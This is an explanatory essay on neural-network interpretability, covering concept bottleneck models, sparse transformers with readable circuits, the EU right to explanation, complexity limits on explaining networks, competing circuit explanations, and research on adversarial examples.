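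A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the second uses only those predictions to choose an answer. A person can correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes. Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020 and tested it on 200 bird species. It was about 80 per cent accurate when they trained both stages together and about 76 per cent when they trained them separately, compared with 82.5 per cent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

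Joint training can raise accuracy by letting the concept predictions carry information that their names don't cover, which defeats the purpose of using named concepts. Suppose a bottleneck model has to do the two-input network's task using only the concepts "x1 is larger" and "x2 is larger". If each concept can only be yes or no, the best second stage answers yes whenever either concept is true, and gets 17 of the 25 inputs right.

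If the first stage now gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as yes, it could learn to give 0.6 when a number is larger by 1 and 0.9 when it is larger by more. Every concept is still correct, but the second stage can get all 25 inputs right by checking for a 0.9. A person would think the model relied on which number was larger, although it relied on the size of the gap. Researchers call this leakage. Forcing the scores to be exactly 0 or 1 prevents it, but then the named concepts have to be enough for the task. The formula that predicts sex from 42 retinal measurements does not have leakage, but it was about 11 points less accurate than the best network.

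### A readable network for diabetic eye disease

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a readable network for detecting diabetic retinopathy. It scores each overlapping patch of 33 by 33 pixels separately for signs of disease, then averages the scores to reach its answer. Training penalises large scores, so most patches end up with scores near zero. The map of scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed, but a deep network still produces each score.

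They describe the readable network's performance as comparable to that of ResNet-50, an ordinary network. On new images from the same source as the training data, it was 90.6 per cent accurate, against 91.4 for ResNet-50. The gap was larger for patients with the disease, of whom the readable network detected 70.9 per cent and ResNet-50 76.5 per cent. Changing the cut-off for a positive answer would change these detection rates, but ResNet-50 also had the higher AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, on seven of the 11 datasets, by up to 0.05. The readable network had the higher AUC on the other four.

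The readable network's map was much better at locating disease. Ophthalmologists had marked damage in 94.1 per cent of the patches it rated most suspicious, compared with 65.6 per cent for guided backpropagation maps of ResNet-50.

Six ophthalmologists then judged whether images showed any sign of the disease. They did so without help, with the network's answer and its confidence, or with the answer, its confidence and up to 12 boxes around suspicious patches.

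| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Images with mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the AI's answer. The further gain from the boxes could be due to chance, even for mild disease, but the boxes did save time. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images, including many that the network got wrong, so the network's accuracy on them was 75 per cent. Three of the six ophthalmologists had also co-written the study, so a trial with independent doctors would be more convincing.

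The design suits early disease, which causes small, separate spots. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that it may not explain advanced disease well, because the damage can cover large parts of the retina.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

Another approach simplifies the inside of the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections to trace.

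They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention step then copies that record to the place where the closing mark belongs.

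Gao and colleagues predicted a model's failure by understanding one of its circuits. The model judges how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. When the researchers instead kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network larger, the circuits became smaller and the predictions better. A larger network has more possible places for the same number of connections. But the researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match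 the best models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether the role of a single weight in such models can be described. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for recognising them. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 per cent.

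On new text, about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models reliably passed, as did 10 per cent in another group's sparse model. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Accuracy, effort and computing

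OpenAI's 16-fold figure for sparse language models compares models with the same prediction error, so it leaves out the extra computing needed to bring a sparse model to that level. Making a model interpretable can reduce its accuracy, take designers' time or require more computing power. It helps to consider these effects separately, because one can be large while the others are small.

For small models, most of the computing goes into the search. The program that found the three rules for predicting arrests looks for the list that minimises:

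share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to remove at least one error per 100 cases. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, but the program uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best one in under a minute. Finding the credit tree with seven ends took 8.1 seconds.

The larger drawback of an understandable model is often the time it takes to design. Someone has to choose meaningful inputs, label the concepts for a bottleneck model, and decide what users will find readable. One doctor who worked with Rudin had spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. This effort can also improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures under New York's streets, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on the original data. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting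 them improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

Developers pay for time and computing, while patients or defendants are harmed when a model is less accurate. Rudin points out that companies can have a financial reason to avoid interpretable models, since they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning black-box models for certain important decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal is to require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

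### When accuracy matters more

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not put explanation ahead of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium steadies the moods of many patients for reasons that are still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them was convincing. In London's view, doctors are justified in using a treatment or a diagnostic system when careful testing shows that it performs well for a particular purpose.

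Rudin would mainly reply that patients rarely face this choice, because a readable model is often just as accurate. When the two are equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box. Rudin and London disagree when the black box is more accurate, as ResNet-50 seems to be on most of the retinal datasets.

In a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, a program learned a readable rule that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had survived more often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it. Testing on past records couldn't reveal the danger, because the pattern was real in those records. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues built an additive model for pneumonia that was about as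 accurate as the black-box models they tried. It showed the effect of asthma as a separate score that doctors could remove.

London could answer that a trial in which doctors act on the predictions would have exposed the problem, which is right in principle, but the trial might have harmed patients first. Unlike a drug, which stays the same from one hospital to the next, a network receives inputs that change with the equipment and the patients, as the COVID-19 X-ray networks showed. Accuracy is therefore the better guide when people can keep checking results where they use the model and a simpler one would be substantially less accurate. Readability matters more when mistakes are discovered late, or when someone has to combine the prediction with facts the model doesn't have. COMPAS, for example, doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know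 this.

### What European law requires

People may also have a legal right to an explanation. EU data protection law entitles someone refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of such an assessment.

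The court decided that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a list of every step isn't enough. It might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. For certain high-risk uses, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

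Neither law requires an inherently interpretable model. A lender could keep a neural network and offer counterfactual explanations, such as "with 1,000 euros less debt, you would have qualified". Rudin objects that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for the person to make.

The words "actually used" may rule out some surrogates. Rudin describes how journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not use race at all, since race is correlated with age and criminal history. A lender that explained its network with such a surrogate could give customers the wrong reasons even if the surrogate predicted most of the network's decisions correctly.

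## What puts a rule beyond human explanation?

A law can require a company to explain the procedure it used even when that procedure is too complex for a person to follow. The rule a network has learned might have no short description, or finding one might take too much computing. Several explanations might fit the network equally well. The rule might also depend on cues that people can't see.

### Rules with no short description

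The code that defines and trains an object-recognition network can be under 100 lines long, and students learn to understand it, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that these weights may not compress into anything much shorter, because they store facts about a complicated world. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a full description has to list them.

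Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go at that level, although people have long tried to condense the game into books. Any short list leaves out many rules that would still improve a player's results. Image recognition seems to be more like Go. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which would take nearly 28 hours to read aloud at one per second.

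Most possible rules have no short description. Ten binary inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and a rule gives yes or no for each, so there are 2^1024 rules. There are fewer than 2^1000 strings of 0s and 1s shorter than 1,000 bits, and in any given language each string can describe at most one rule. Fewer than one rule in 2^24, or about 17 million, therefore has a description under 1,000 bits. For every other rule, the shortest description is at most 24 bits shorter than a list of all 1,024 answers.

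But learned rules are not a random sample of possible rules. Any network that fits on a computer is already a very short description of its own rule. A network with 100 million 32-bit weights takes up 3.2 billion bits, while a table of its answers would be vastly longer because it would need an entry for every possible image. The counting argument doesn't show whether the weights themselves have a shorter description.

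Accuracy on new inputs is evidence that a rule has some structure. The modular addition network was almost always right on pairs it had not trained on. If the answers had followed no pattern, it would have been right on about one new pair in 113.

However, structure doesn't guarantee brevity. A rule that is wrong in at least 1 per cent of cases has a chance of at most 0.99^100,000, or about one in 2^1450, of matching 100,000 random examples. Fewer than 2^1000 rules have descriptions under 1,000 bits, so the chance that any such inaccurate rule matches every example is at most about one in 2^450. A short rule that fits so many examples is therefore almost certainly accurate. Accurate rules can also be long. For example, a program can be accurate if it stores all its training photographs and gives each new photograph the label of the stored one most like it, but its rule is as long as the collection.

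The temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of countless atoms, and some people hope that networks have a similar summary. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison fails for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique. Most neurons in the modular addition network are close to interchangeable, but an image classifier's neurons for dog ears and car wheels need separate descriptions.

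A network that grades retinas has fewer kinds of things to recognise than one that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, so it is more likely to have a short description, although nobody has shown how short. A partial description, like the chick sexers' rule about the bead, may also be good enough. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, but they also suggest looking for a proof that this is impossible.

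### Questions that take too long to answer

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take too long. Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a method that always solved the problem quickly could be used to quickly solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

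*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applied this theory to four questions about a model's decision. Every input is 0 or 1, like the answers on a yes-or-no form. "Fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
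| Do these particular inputs guarantee the answer? | fast | fast | co-NP-complete |
| Can some set of at most k inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | fast | harder than NP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Co-NP-complete problems are the counterpart of NP-complete ones in which the task is to prove that no counterexample exists. #P-complete problems require a count, and experts believe they are harder still. A program can at least estimate the count quickly for a weighted sum, but under standard assumptions no program can do so for networks.

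Questions about a weighted sum are easy to answer because each input has a separate effect. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a phone contract, and approves anyone with at least 5. An applicant with all four has 10 points. To find the fewest changes that would lead to a refusal, we can remove the largest items first. Losing the job leaves 6 points and losing the savings as well leaves 3, so it takes two changes. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so this shortcut fails. Testing every set of ten inputs out of 100 instead would take about 17 trillion runs of the network.

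Depth adds to the difficulty. Under further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues proved that the first question in the table is harder to answer for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for the same kind with six.

Yet one of the four questions is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people can understand when they are short. These results measure how hard it is to answer particular questions about a whole class of models, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the definitive meaning of interpretability.

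Checking an explanation can be hard too. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". Running the network on a single counterexample is enough to refute such a rule, but deciding whether the rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. This applies to rules that compare single inputs with fixed values, rules with weighted sums, and the "at least M of N" conditions in TREPAN's trees.

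The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "a is true or b is false or c is true", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each letter that meets all of them. Wurm builds a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when it has none. A method that quickly checked such rules for every network would also quickly settle every puzzle of this kind. Wurm also found that checking whether a list of rules contradicts itself, or whether the list determines the output for every input, is at least as hard.

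Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, obtained similar results for circuits. They showed that it is NP-complete to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that gives the network's answer to one input when everything else is off. Finding one that works for every input is harder. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers or a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable.

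Some looser tasks are fast. One is finding neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another, which may partly explain why researchers have made more progress with naming neurons than with complete circuits. Another is finding a circuit that gives the right answer for one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A program can switch off neurons one after another, in any order, until the answer changes, then switch the last one back on. If it repeatedly halves the range it searches instead of testing every neuron in turn, it can find such a neuron among 1,000 in about ten runs.

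Most of the rest of that circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think that a well-known automatic method, which removes parts one at a time if the output hardly changes, finds circuits of this looser kind. That would explain why the circuits it finds often contain superfluous parts or fail on other inputs.

The main reply is that all these results concern the worst case. They imply that no method is fast for every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, but a network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that helps, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They add that programs for solving logic puzzles often work reasonably well in practice, and that some questions about circuits can be translated into such puzzles. Other researchers are still pursuing exact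 methods. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Taufeeque and colleagues explained most of the Sokoban network without a method that works for every network, because the Sokoban network's plan was visible in single channels. Computational hardness matters more to someone who wants a guarantee about every possible input to a large network than to someone who will accept an explanation that has passed many varied tests.

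### Several explanations for one network

Two competing explanations of a network can both pass every test. This differs from the problem posed by the Rashomon set, because both explanations describe the same network.

The two-input network adds h1 and h2 and outputs yes if the total exceeds 1. A rival explanation is that it takes the larger of h1 and h2 and outputs yes if that exceeds 1. Since at least one of the two neurons is always at zero, the total equals the larger value. The two explanations also predict the same result when someone switches off either neuron.

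A researcher could try to tell the explanations apart by running the network on one input while setting h1 to the value it has for another. With 25 inputs, there are 25 × 25 = 625 combinations. The explanations differ in only 16 of them, where both neurons are at 1, a state that no real input produces. Someone who tried 20 combinations at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all 16.

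The location of a rule can also be ambiguous. Suppose a network has to output yes when two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. It has three identical copies of a neuron h1 and three of a neuron h2, and it outputs yes if the sum of their outputs exceeds 0.5. Any circuit with at least one copy of each neuron gets all four possible inputs right. There are 7 × 7 = 49 such circuits, and nine of them have only two neurons, so the network has no single smallest circuit.

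In 2025, researchers reported both kinds of ambiguity in small neural networks. Several algorithms could each perfectly predict the results of swapping activations, and several parts of a network could match the same algorithm equally well. Adolfi and colleagues point out that current methods for finding circuits often give conflicting results in larger networks, although faults in the methods may cause some of the conflict.

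Two explanations can differ without contradicting each other. With whole numbers, the two-input network detects a difference of at least 2, and it also adds two activations and compares the total with 1. The first statement describes what the network computes and the second describes how. The Clock and Pizza accounts of modular addition may also be compatible, as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. But this doesn't reconcile the claim that the network adds the activations with the claim that it takes the larger one. Those claims describe different steps at the same level, and the weights show that the network adds.

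Another reply is that people may not need a single explanation. They could accept any that correctly predicts the network's answers and the effects of the changes they plan to make. A user of the two-input network loses nothing by believing that it takes the larger value, but an engineer who planned to alter the network so that both neurons could be active together would need to know that it adds the values. Researchers who want to narrow the range of acceptable explanations can require each one to pass several kinds of test, including a comparison with the network's weights.

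### Patterns that people can't see

An explanation also has to use terms that its reader can connect with something they know. This is difficult if the network relies on patterns that people don't notice. The main evidence that networks do this comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person even though the network now labels it a frog.

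Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether these alterations carry information about real photographs:

1. They trained an ordinary network on labelled photographs.
2. They picked a new label for each training photograph and altered the photograph slightly until the network gave that label.
3. They trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels.
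4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they picked the new labels at random. In another, they gave every photograph of one kind the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as frogs. The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and from a subset of ImageNet.

| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
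|---|---|---|
| Correct, with unaltered photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Consistently wrong | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from the photographs used in the last row would call every dog a frog and score zero. The new network must have learned from faint patterns that the alterations added, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is robust if the average stays above zero even after the worst small change, δ, to each image:

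average of [ lowest value of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

Many weak cues can together make a feature that is useful but not robust. Suppose each of n pixels is brighter in cat pictures than in dog pictures by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation, and that the pixels vary independently along bell curves. The best accuracy from adding up their brightness is:

accuracy = Φ(0.1 × √n / 2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A rule that uses one pixel is right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, but one that uses 1,000 pixels is right 94 per cent of the time. Darkening every pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation turns a typical cat's total into a typical dog's. Pixels in real photographs don't vary independently, but the example shows how a rule can be accurate even when nobody could see any of its cues.

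Ilyas and colleagues conclude that when a network relies on patterns people can't see, explanations of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Making the network explainable would then require changing its training. Their claim is stronger than the finding that networks rely more on texture than on shape, since people can at least see texture.

Later work narrowed the claim. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got accuracies of 62 and 33.4 per cent. They then made alterations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way from different starting weights. New networks that learned from these images scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent on ordinary photographs, about as well as guessing. Such alterations exploit blind spots in one network rather than patterns in the data.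 When no pixel could change by more than 3 steps on a scale of 255, about 40 per cent of successful alterations were mostly of this kind. When the limit was 8 steps, almost none were. An account of how a network recognises ordinary frogs therefore has to include the faint patterns, but not the network's blind spots.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They tried three other methods, including one in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. In the least favourable case, networks trained on the faint patterns from CIFAR-10 reached 31 per cent of the accuracy they had with full images, compared with 79 per cent for patterns that people can see. Li and colleagues therefore describe the faint patterns as shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. In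 philosophy, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning. If the patterns are shortcuts, people may learn little about frogs from them, but a network that uses them is no easier to explain.

It is also unclear how well people can see these patterns. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often anticipate a network's answers to misleading images, including some that looked like television static. Other researchers found, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, that people's agreement with the network fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Participants seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour.

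Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much fainter alterations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, neither version showed a cat, but the researchers had altered one to make networks more likely to answer "cat" and the other to make "truck" more likely. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Across three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people agreed with the networks roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

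Human vision therefore picks up some of the same information, but too weakly to make an explanation useful. If each person were right 55 per cent of the time and guessed independently, a majority vote would need about 270 people to be right 95 per cent of the time.

People can describe things they can't see. Physicists, for example, can measure ultraviolet light and explain its effects. People can also learn concepts they have no word for, as the grandmasters may have done. In the example of cats and dogs, a program could print all 1,000 pixels and their weights, but the list is long and no single pixel matters much, so the rule would still have no short description.

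Developers can instead discourage a network from using faint patterns by training it on altered images with the correct labels. When Crawford and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy on images with adversarial changes of up to 8 steps rose from 0.7 to 61.6 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent.
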